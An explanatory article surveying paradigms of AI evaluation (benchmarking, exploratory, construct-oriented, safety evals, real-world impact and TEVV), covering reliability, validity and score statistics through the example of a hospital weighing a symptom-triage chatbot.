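# Paradigms of AI evaluation: benchmarks, construct measurement, exploratory experiments, interactive evaluation and TEVV compared

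## What an AI evaluation is and what it is judged on

Artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is the practice of measuring how an AI system behaves, and predicting its future behaviour and effects, to inform decisions about its use. This definition comes from *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts the field into six research traditions, or paradigms. It leaves out attempts to interpret a system's inner workings, though these may also help to predict behaviour. Decisions that an evaluation can inform include whether to use a system for some purpose, deploy it in some setting, or redesign it (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

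*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurement from evaluation, although in everyday talk "the evaluation" often just means the score. A measurement assigns a value, such as 15 of 20 olympiad mathematics problems solved, and an evaluation interprets that value, for example as proficiency in competition-level algebra. Someone may then make the much broader claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as people do. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

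### A hospital and a chatbot

A hospital might have to decide whether patients may use a chatbot to judge how urgent their symptoms are. The patient describes the symptoms, and the chatbot may ask a few follow-up questions, then gives one of four recommendations: call an ambulance, come to the emergency department today, see a family doctor this week, or manage at home. Someone may die if the chatbot understates the urgency, and overstating it fills the emergency department with people who did not need to come.

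The hospital is invented, but real hospitals make this kind of decision. In December 2026 the Duke Cancer Institute was extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). A hospital also can't keep patients away from chatbots by refusing to offer one. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) describes how patients already use ChatGPT and similar tools to research symptoms and make sense of test results. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the hospital's chatbot with whatever patients would otherwise do, which may well be to ask a different chatbot.

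The hospital would give patients a product, which includes more than a model. A language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The product adds standing instructions, filters, a screen design, perhaps a link to the patient's record, and a rule for when a nurse steps in. For instance, Novant Health is embedding a product named PatientGPT in the workflows of its patient-record system, according to *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026). Wallach and colleagues use "system" for both a bare model and a set of software components that includes one, which simplifies exposition, but a buyer needs to distinguish the two. The product can be safer than the model if its instructions force a question about chest pain, or less safe if a length limit cuts off the final warning. If the supplier changes the model but keeps the product name, last year's results no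 longer describe the product patients will use.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes them in nearly those words. If an examiner asks the chatbot to diagnose a textbook case of meningitis and it gets the answer right, it has the capability. Its propensities also help determine whether it will raise meningitis unasked with a parent who plainly wants to hear that the rash is nothing.

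Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It is capable of producing the best allocation but regularly fails to because of this bias. In their model, more capability always raises the chance of success on a task, while a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, can cause failure when it is either too strong or too weak. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. Similarly, a triage chatbot that is not cautious enough misses emergencies, and one that is too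 cautious sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

Test results are only indirect evidence of a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it on a particular occasion. If a chatbot misses a stroke because the web form cut the patient's message in half, it has performed badly, but we still don't know whether it could have recognized the stroke from the full message.

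The word "capability" also causes confusion between institutions. Burden and colleagues point out that regulators and AI developers evaluate systems to find out whether they are safe to deploy, while companies adopting AI want to know whether a system can take over particular tasks, and both groups call this "capability evaluation". Suppose the hospital's product runs on a large general-purpose model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a model with "high impact capabilities" has extra duties, including evaluations to identify and reduce systemic risks. An official who requests a capability evaluation may therefore want to know whether the model could help an amateur produce a pathogen, while the hospital manager wants to know whether the product can sort symptom messages well enough to relieve the nurses. A high score would worry the official but encourage the manager. *Evaluation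 Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of recommended practice, found that the word "evaluation" is also used loosely, for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society.

### Different questions, different evidence

The manager's request is itself several questions, and an answer to one may be nearly worthless as an answer to another.

If the hospital wants to know which of five candidate models scores best, it needs a benchmark, here a fixed set of symptom descriptions with an agreed answer for each and one scoring rule. Using the same test for every model makes the comparison fair, because differences in the scores can then come only from the models and from chance.

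The winning score doesn't show what the chatbot understands. The chatbot may weigh the symptoms against the patient's age and history, or it may simply react to the words "chest pain". More items of the same sort will not settle this, because the chatbot would do well on them either way. The hospital would need experiments that change one feature at a time, for example by describing the same heart attack with and without that phrase. Or it could commission a test that uses items whose demands are known and estimates an underlying ability from which ones the chatbot passes and fails.

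An average score can hide the chatbot's worst failures. A chatbot that is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 may be wrong in ten harmless ones or in the ten that matter most. To find out, people or programs have to try situations likely to make it fail, such as messages full of misspellings, patients who play down their pain, and relatives who argue with the advice until the chatbot softens it. These tests can reveal specific failures that the supplier can fix. If they find none, the chatbot may be safe, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

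None of this involves patients, who leave out the decisive symptom, misread the advice or ignore it. To learn what patients do with the chatbot, the hospital has to observe them, preferably in a trial that randomly assigns some to the chatbot and others to their usual resources. Researchers have already used this design to study medical advice. The choice of outcome also matters a great deal. Hughes reports that Duke's pilot reduced the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses. This is good for workload, but calls to nurses would also fall if an agent wrongly reassured people who were seriously ill.

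Finally, the hospital's lawyers may want to know what anyone can guarantee. Testing shows only how the system behaves on the cases tested, however many there are. A guarantee requires a precisely stated property and a proof that it holds for every input in a stated set. For example, an engineer could prove that the ordinary software around the model shows the emergency number whenever a patient ticks the box for difficulty breathing. A property like "the advice is suitably urgent" is far too vague to prove.

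### Reliability and validity

Psychologists worked on most of these difficulties long before AI researchers did, because they also use test answers to infer things they cannot observe directly. AI evaluators now use their vocabulary.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises classical test theory, which treats an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus error *E*. Reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*, or the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. Adding equivalent items makes a test more reliable. If a test has reliability *ρ*, a version *k* times as long has reliability *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.6 raises its reliability to 0.75, and reaching 0.9 takes six times the original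 length. If the hospital's five candidates are almost equally good, their true scores vary little, and even a careful test will rank them largely by error.

An evaluation can be inconsistent in several ways. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) distinguishes agreement among the items of one test, agreement between two equivalent versions of it, and agreement among the raters who mark the answers. Two nurses may grade the same chatbot reply differently, and the chatbot may reply differently when it gets the same message twice. An evaluation can also be consistent without measuring what it is meant to, which Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". For example, if the nurses grade conversations with simulated patients who write far more clearly than real ones, they can agree perfectly and still learn little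 about how the chatbot performs with real patients.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reasoning ability or clinical judgement. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that met in the early 1950s to decide what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained it with a hypothetical example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure academic ambition. No single correlation can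 settle this, so the investigator must check whether X also correlates with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of tenseness, and whether it is unrelated to things that would go with ambition, such as career aims.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick added that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, rather than of the test itself. He named two threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as when doctors write the symptom descriptions and the chatbot never has to draw information out of a confused patient. Scores can also depend on something irrelevant to the construct. A chatbot trained on the test cases scores too high, and one that gives the right answer in a format the marking program rejects scores too low.

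Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this into a procedure of writing out the reasoning from the score to the decision, then looking for evidence on its weakest step. Peh and colleagues summarise a later form in which the reasoning has four steps. For the hospital, they would be as follows.

- **Scoring:** the marks reflect the quality of the replies, which assumes a correct answer key.
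- **Generalisation:** the result on these 200 written cases would hold for other written cases like them.
- **Extrapolation:** it would also hold for patients typing on their phones.
- **Decision:** the hospital should therefore offer the chatbot, which assumes some view of how many saved nurse calls are worth one missed stroke.

Kane warned that without such an outline, people gather whatever evidence is easiest to get. For example, the hospital could add 2,000 more written cases and greatly strengthen the generalisation step, even though the doubtful step is extrapolation.

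Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts a later outcome. A test can have it even if nobody knows what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may still use a block test because the score predicts something the employer does care about. The outcome needs checking too. If the hospital compares the chatbot's scores with the urgency ratings that nurses later give the same patients, a disagreement may be the nurses' mistake.

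Messick treated every kind of validity evidence, including prediction, as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep these kinds of evidence separate because a modest claim needs only some of them. This separation is useful to a hospital, for example, because a score can predict next month's errors well even if nobody knows what ability it reflects. That may be enough until the patients or the model change.

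### Generalisability, predictive power and cost

Three standards allow comparison between evaluations as different as a benchmark and a clinical trial. The first is generalisability, which is how far a result holds for untested items, users, settings or systems. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes the same concern as external validity, or whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which people will use the system. If the hospital tested its chatbot on adults who wrote in English about their own symptoms, the result may not hold for a grandmother who describes a toddler's fever in Spanish.

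Predictive power is predictive validity applied to a whole way of evaluating, meaning how well its results forecast what happens later. The hospital would like to use a score from March to predict how many patients the chatbot will misdirect next winter, and it would gain even more from predicting which patients. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that organisations should worry less about whether a system is reliable on every task than about whether they can predict where it will fail. A chatbot that is poor at children's fevers and good at everything else is usable, provided the hospital knows this and sends those cases to a nurse.

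An evaluation is judged partly on the money, staff time and scarce expertise it needs, the delay before it gives results, and any risk to the people who take part. The hospital could run 500 written cases through a chatbot in an afternoon, once it has the cases and an answer key. A randomised trial needs ethical approval, recruitment and months of follow-up, and by the time the results arrive the supplier may have replaced the model.

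## The survey that sorted AI evaluations into six paradigms

The hospital would need several kinds of study to answer its questions, and researchers who specialise in one kind often overlook work of the other kinds. To describe these research communities, Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers on evaluating AI and labelled each by its goals, methods and research culture. They identified six paradigms, meaning groups of studies that share methods, goals and assumptions about evidence. They consider this grouping useful but accept that other people might divide the field differently.

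### Choosing and labelling the papers

Burden and colleagues aimed to represent the field rather than cover every paper. They looked for papers that differed from one another, concentrated on the previous five years, and added some older work that researchers still use, such as the ImageNet image-recognition test of 2009. Evaluations of any kind of AI system, component or algorithm were eligible.

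Besides research on systems' inner workings, they left out purely theoretical papers, methods for making existing evaluations cheaper, and studies of how people think about or react to AI. For example, they would exclude a study of whether patients trust a triage chatbot but include a trial of whether it helps them.

The researchers labelled the papers on eleven dimensions. Three concern the goals of a study: what property it measures (such as performance, safety, fairness or cost), how it summarises the results, and whether it tests a whole system, a component or an algorithm. Five concern method: whether the study reports scores or estimates a construct, where its tasks come from, how the test proceeds, what the evaluators compare the answers with, and whether the system picks an answer or writes one. The other three record who carries out the evaluation, why, and from what discipline.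 A paper can have several labels on one dimension, for instance if it uses the same tasks to measure both performance and safety.

### What separates one kind of study from another

Some of these dimensions, such as whether a system picks an answer or writes one, did little to distinguish the paradigms. Four others distinguish them best.

One is how a study condenses many results into a summary. Hernández-Orallo gave formulas for the simplest options in *AI Evaluation* (2014), a decade before he co-wrote the survey. Let *R*(*μ*) be a system's expected result on problem *μ*, and *p*(*μ*) the probability that *μ* comes up. The average is the sum of *p*(*μ*) × *R*(*μ*) over all problems, and the worst case is the smallest *R*(*μ*). Suppose the triage chatbot gives the right advice in 96% of ordinary cases but only 40% of children's fevers, and fevers make up 5% of messages. Its average is 0.95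 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 93%, and its worst case is 40%.

A study can also describe how performance varies with the input, such as with the type of case or its difficulty. This takes more work but is more useful when conditions change. If fevers rise to 20% of messages in winter, the hospital can use the two separate figures to work out a new average of about 85%, which it could not do from the 93% alone. Finally, some researchers read through a system's answers and describe its failures in words.

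Studies also differ in whether they report only observed scores, such as 80% on a set of arithmetic questions, or use them to estimate a construct, such as arithmetic ability.

The protocol is how the test unfolds. A fixed protocol gives every system the same starting tasks. Alternatively, a program may generate new tasks for each system by following set rules. An adaptive test chooses later tasks based on earlier answers, for example by making them harder after a success. In an interactive test, a person guides the process as it runs.

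The motive may be to compare systems, to understand why a system behaves as it does, or to gain assurance that it will behave acceptably. Two studies with different motives can use the same test items. The hospital could use its messages with and without the words "chest pain" to rank five chatbots or to experiment on one of them. Burden and colleagues would call the ranking benchmarking and the experiment exploratory, so their labels apply to studies rather than tests.

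### The six paradigms

Most of the six paradigms correspond to something the hospital might do. Benchmarking means scoring all the candidates on one test. Exploratory evaluation means changing one feature at a time to test a hypothesis, and construct-oriented evaluation means estimating an underlying ability. Burden and colleagues use "Evals" for searching for unsafe behaviour or dangerous capabilities, but "safety evals" is clearer because many people call any evaluation an eval. Real-world impact studies measure what changes when people use a system. In the survey, TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) means checking a system against stated requirements, as in software engineering, although official bodies often use the term for any kind of testing.

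The table gives the most common labels in each paradigm and a paper that Burden and colleagues consider typical of it. A dash means that the dimension was uninformative for that paradigm.

| Paradigm | Typical paper | Summary of results | Measurement | Protocol | Motive | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | ImageNet, an image-recognition test | Average | Observed | Fixed | Comparison | 72 (57%) |
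| Exploratory | The Reversal Curse, on models that learn "A is B" but not "B is A" | Average or manual inspection | Observed | – | Understanding | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | Guinet and colleagues' use of psychometrics on language models | Function of the input | Construct | – | Understanding | 15 (12%) |
| Safety evals | Ganguli and colleagues' red teaming of language models | Extreme or average | Observed | Interactive | Assurance or understanding | 13 (10%) |
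| TEVV | Yang and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning | Extreme | Observed | – | Assurance | 10 (7.9%) |
| Real-world impact | Collins and colleagues' study of how helpful people find language models for mathematics | Average | Observed | – | Comparison | 4 (3.2%) |

The counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. The percentages fit a total of 126 papers, so six were probably counted twice.

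The paradigms also differ in the systems they cover. Benchmarking covers nearly every kind of AI, but the safety evals and exploratory papers almost all dealt with language models, and TEVV mostly dealt with systems that act, such as self-driving cars. This makes the paradigms harder to compare. If TEVV studies give stronger guarantees than safety evals, one reason may be that a driving controller has a narrower job than a chatbot.

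### Distances between papers

To check whether the papers really form groups, Burden and colleagues calculated how far apart each pair of papers was. They used the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of labels two papers share divided by the number of different labels they have between them:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two invented papers, with labels typical of their paradigms on seven of the dimensions, illustrate how distance is calculated. The benchmark paper is labelled *performance, average, observed, fixed, objective answer, researchers, comparison*. The red-teaming paper is labelled *safety, extreme, observed, interactive, subjective judgement, researchers, assurance*. Together they have twelve different labels and share two, *observed* and *researchers*, so their distance is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. The distance ranges from 0 for papers with identical labels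 to 1 for papers with no labels in common.

A hypothetical fixed test of safety has the same labels as the benchmark paper, except that *safety* replaces *performance*. It shares six of eight labels with the benchmark paper, a distance of 0.25, and three of eleven with the red-teaming paper, a distance of 0.73. It would therefore be grouped with the benchmarks, even though it has the same subject as the red-teaming paper.

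Burden and colleagues then used UMAP, a program that draws a flat map on which items with small distances between them tend to lie close together, and coloured each paper by its paradigm. The colours form visible clusters. This is some evidence that the paradigms reflect real groupings among the papers, but the same team chose the dimensions, labelled the papers and assigned the paradigms, so a fair amount of agreement was likely anyway. The formula also gives every label the same weight. A difference in academic discipline counts as much as a difference in motive, and "fixed" is as far from "adaptive" as from "interactive". In a stricter check, outsiders would sort the papers without seeing the six names.

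### Where interactive evaluation fits

Burden and colleagues don't include interactive evaluation among the six paradigms because they treat it as a protocol. It is typical of safety evals, since red-teamers deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail and decide what to try next based on what it just did. Some real-world impact studies are also interactive, while others use a fixed set of tasks.

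Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that interactive evaluation should be its own paradigm, but they define it differently. They call a test interactive if what the system encounters next depends on what it did earlier and that dependence matters to the judgement. No person has to take part, and a long conversation doesn't qualify if someone scripted all the prompts in advance.

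Some common tests are interactive under one definition and fixed under the other. Suppose a computer program plays a patient and answers the triage chatbot's follow-up questions. Xuan and colleagues would call this test interactive, because the chatbot learns about the patient's stiff neck only if it asks. Burden and colleagues would call it fixed if every chatbot starts with the same opening message, because they allow a fixed test to unfold differently depending on the system's own decisions. Both groups would call it interactive if a nurse played the patient and improvised to probe for weaknesses.

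Xuan and colleagues have good reason to want the distinction. A test that scores only the final advice would treat two chatbots as equal if both ended by sending a patient to hospital, even if one had first spent ten minutes insisting that nothing was wrong. When Xuan and colleagues mapped existing interactive tests, they found that many record the whole sequence of actions but score only the outcome, and that few check whether a system can recover from its mistakes.

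Still, the survey seems to be missing a label rather than a seventh paradigm. Researchers can use such tests to rank agents, look for dangerous behaviour or test a hypothesis, so papers that use them would fall into several of the existing groups.

### Papers that cross the boundaries

Burden and colleagues describe two hybrids. Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write a large and varied set of questions, which combines the standard tests of benchmarking with the aims of safety evals. CogBench (Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) combines construct-oriented and exploratory work. It uses psychological experiments to measure different constructs in language models, and also tests hypotheses, such as whether training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them more human-like.

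Misuse trials are another hybrid, with a goal taken from safety evals and a method taken from real-world impact studies. Researchers might give some novices access to a model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a task relevant to biological weapons. Such trials are usually called "uplift" studies, but the name doesn't settle which paradigm they belong to, because organisations define it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute uses the term for research on how bad actors might use AI to do harm, while the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI.

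### How well the scheme holds up

The counts in the table are a poor guide to how common each kind of evaluation is. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may be biased, and that the field's focus on language models may have led them to include too many benchmarking papers. To correct for this, they drew on their broad experience and sought out unusual papers. That probably made the collection more varied, but it can't make the proportions accurate, since nobody knows how many unusual papers there should have been. Trials and engineering tests may also appear in medical or engineering journals, where a search centred on AI research would miss them.

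For comparison, the review behind *Evaluation Cards* followed a preregistered plan and selected 52 papers from 748 candidates. Two reviewers independently coded 730 recommendations from these papers. On questions with a single answer, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was between 0.865 and 0.895. Burden and colleagues report no agreement figure. They say that ambiguous dimensions can lead raters to disagree, and they found it hard to separate averages from functional summaries. For example, separate averages for easy and hard items are, in effect, a very crude curve of performance against difficulty.

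An earlier project shows how much raters can disagree about such classifications. In *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) described 23 benchmarks, competitions and datasets using 18 questions, or "facets". Four raters coded 13 of the instruments, and two coded each of the other ten. For 22 of the 23 instruments, the raters agreed unanimously on whether the purpose was research or certification. They were unanimous for only nine on whether the instrument measures task performance or a capability, and for 11 on whether it treats its items as one undivided set, allows analysis by features such as difficulty, or adapts to the system.

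On the ten instruments with two raters, the pair agreed about capability four times, when they would have agreed about five times by tossing coins. The raters were students, and specialists like Burden and colleagues might do better. But the question itself is part of the problem, since object recognition, for example, is arguably both a specific task and a visual capability. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo later extended the exercise to 36 instruments for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the same two facets were again among those with the least agreement.

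These facets closely resemble the two dimensions that separate construct-oriented evaluation from benchmarking: what a study measures and how it summarises the results. The boundary between those two paradigms is therefore one of the least certain in the scheme. The difference between a fixed test and a person improvising attacks is much clearer.

The real-world impact group has a different weakness, since its profile rests on only four papers. Burden and colleagues single out two. One is about how helpful people find language models for mathematics. In the other, by Si and colleagues (2025), reviewers judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel but less feasible than ideas from people. Neither study measured a change in how well people do their work. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot prevents missed strokes would do better to start from the clinical trials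 that Burden and colleagues mention as the source of the paradigm's methods than from these studies. TEVV's typical labels are not much more reliable, because its ten papers span fields as different as game-like simulations and autonomous driving.

### Other ways to divide the field

Hernández-Orallo's 2014 scheme mainly distinguishes evaluating what a system does from evaluating what it can do or learn. He recommended task-oriented tests for specialised systems and ability-oriented tests for general ones, because a general system will face problems that nobody included in the test. His distinction resembles the survey's distinction between observed scores and constructs, but he also advised which to use. By that advice, a hospital could test a single-purpose triage program on triage cases alone, whereas the developer of the general model behind it would need to measure abilities.

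Within task-oriented testing, Hernández-Orallo distinguished judgement by or against humans (as in the Turing test), sets of problems, and matches between systems. The six-paradigm scheme has no separate category for matches, and Burden and colleagues count RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, as benchmarking. This fits awkwardly with their own account of benchmarking, in which every system faces the same conditions. A robot team's results depend on its opponents, so they may change from year to year even if the team does not.

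Cohn and colleagues describe each instrument separately with 18 answers, so they had no need to sort the instruments into groups. Many of their facets also concern quality, such as whether a test is reliable and whether its items are representative. Burden and colleagues left out such facets because they apply to every paradigm. The hospital can therefore use their scheme to identify what kind of evidence a paper offers, but not to judge how good that evidence is. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) also describes evaluations one at a time, using a questionnaire about their context, scope, structure, method and alignment.

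*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers by how much of a system's surroundings each considers. For misinformation, the capability layer covers whether a system produces false statements, the human interaction layer covers whether users believe them, and the systemic impact layer covers whether trust in shared media declines. "Capability" is broader here than in most other work, and includes the contents of a system's training data and its tendency to repeat stereotypes. The boundaries between layers are gradual. For example, trying to break a system's safeguards tests its capability, but can also show how difficult a malicious user would find it.

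Most work in five of the six paradigms would belong to the capability layer. Burden and colleagues expect studies of neglected social risks to fall under the real-world impact paradigm, but this would group two different kinds of research together. A trial with 500 patients can show whether a chatbot helps them choose the right care. The effects on family doctors when a whole country asks chatbots first are harder to study in such a trial, because they may appear only once most people have changed their habits. The three layers are more informative about this difference than the six paradigms.

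Classifications from 2026 divide the field in other ways. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety assessments by whether they concern capabilities or propensities, and by whether they examine behaviour or the processes inside the system. This classification includes the internal methods that Burden and colleagues excluded, although the paper argues that practically all useful assessments are still behavioural. Xuan and colleagues classify interactive tests by what the system interacts with (tools, users, other agents or a mixture) and by what the evaluators judge, such as success, efficiency, recovery from errors or safety.

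*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) instead groups evaluations by whether a program, people or another AI model does the scoring. This division is practical for planning a budget, but it doesn't line up with the survey's paradigms. If the hospital replaced its answer key with a language model that marks the replies, its test would change category under this scheme, but Burden and colleagues would still class it as a benchmark.

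*AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on production tasks, uses "paradigm" to mean a scoring method, such as comparison with a reference answer, marking against a rubric, or formal verification. It lists mathematical proofs and code logic under formal verification, as ways to check an agent's work on particular tasks. In the TEVV tradition, formal verification means proving something about the system itself. A buyer who reads that a supplier's evaluation included formal verification would therefore need to ask whether the supplier proved a property of the product or only checked some of its answers.

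## Standardised benchmarks

Benchmarking is the largest of the six paradigms in the survey, and developers usually quote benchmark results when they announce a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a common definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that people treat, together, as representing some task or ability. Most of the arguments are about whether they do represent it. Anyone with access to the dataset and the metric can inspect them, but their link to an ability is often just an assumption.

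### From items to a ranking

SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, shows how a benchmark works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its design. The items are problems that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model solves the item only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of items it solves, and a leaderboard ranks models by score.

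Many benchmarks score answers by exact matching. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an answer counts as correct if it matches the answer key exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items, while 17.1% used a language model to judge some answers.

A fair ranking requires that every system get the same items, scoring, instructions, tools and number of attempts. If one triage chatbot can search the web during the test and another can't, a hospital comparing them won't know whether a higher score comes from a better model or from web search.

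This approach became established in speech recognition in the 1980s. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency gave competing teams the same training recordings, and a neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards, scored their programs on recordings the teams had not heard. Researchers now call this arrangement the Common Task Framework. Today's benchmarks keep the shared task and metric, but most have public test items, and developers often test their own models and report the scores themselves.

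### How much of a gap is luck

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the items its makers could have written, so a score depends partly on which ones they happened to choose. If a system gets a proportion *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose one triage chatbot gets 80% of 500 cases right and another gets 83%. The standard errors of these scores are 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.5 points. The 3-point gap is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good chatbots would differ by at least this much about one time in five, and researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call it real. A 3-point gap would reach that threshold with about 1,300 cases instead of 500.

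This calculation wastes information because it ignores that both chatbots answered the same questions, which lets the hospital compare them item by item. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error for this comparison as the standard deviation of the differences between the two systems' scores on each item, divided by √*n*. Suppose the better chatbot is right and the other wrong on 35 cases, the reverse is true on 20, and they are both right or both wrong on the remaining 445. The standard error falls to 1.5 points, so the 3-point gap is now two standard errors.

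Item-by-item comparison helps most when the systems tend to fail on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. For the two chatbots, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a typical pair with this gap would still be only 1.7 standard errors apart.

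Scores also vary by chance because the same language model can give different answers to the same question. Wang found that when researchers compare models item by item, this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Researchers can easily reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect the difference. Comparing item by item lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

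*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies established statistical methods to language model evaluations. Still, only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the differences between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

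Even published standard errors may be too small, because the formula assumes that every answer is independent. That assumption fails if, say, 500 answers come from 50 cases that each appear in ten wordings. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

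### What the scores measure

Even a precise score may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests. Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers try to show that it does. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, and 29 specialists annotated the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

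More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on items that were easy to obtain, which can distort results in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

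The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 papers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test may also be good even if its paper omits evidence of validity, so finding out what the tests measure requires running them and comparing the results.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They used correlations much as Cronbach and Meehl did in the anxiety example. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should be more like each other than like the ranking from a test of something else, such as bias.

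Seventeen of the benchmarks were about capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were about safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Because papers describe their aims in different ways, Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks with similar aims under one label. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median model, and four on which their model rankings disagreed with those of an earlier project, HELM. The rankings probably disagreed because the two projects prompted the models differently. The comparison with HELM was rather weak, since the projects had only three models in common. The main results cover the remaining 48 benchmarks.

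Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. If the hospital chose a chatbot for its low bias, its choice could easily depend on which bias benchmark it used. The benchmarks may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several different things, and a model could be fair in one way and unfair in another.

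The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, as reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. Summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others. Desai and colleagues also tested this on individual items, using a statistical model that estimates ability from right and wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers first with one ability for both and then with a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The average increase for two safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.032.

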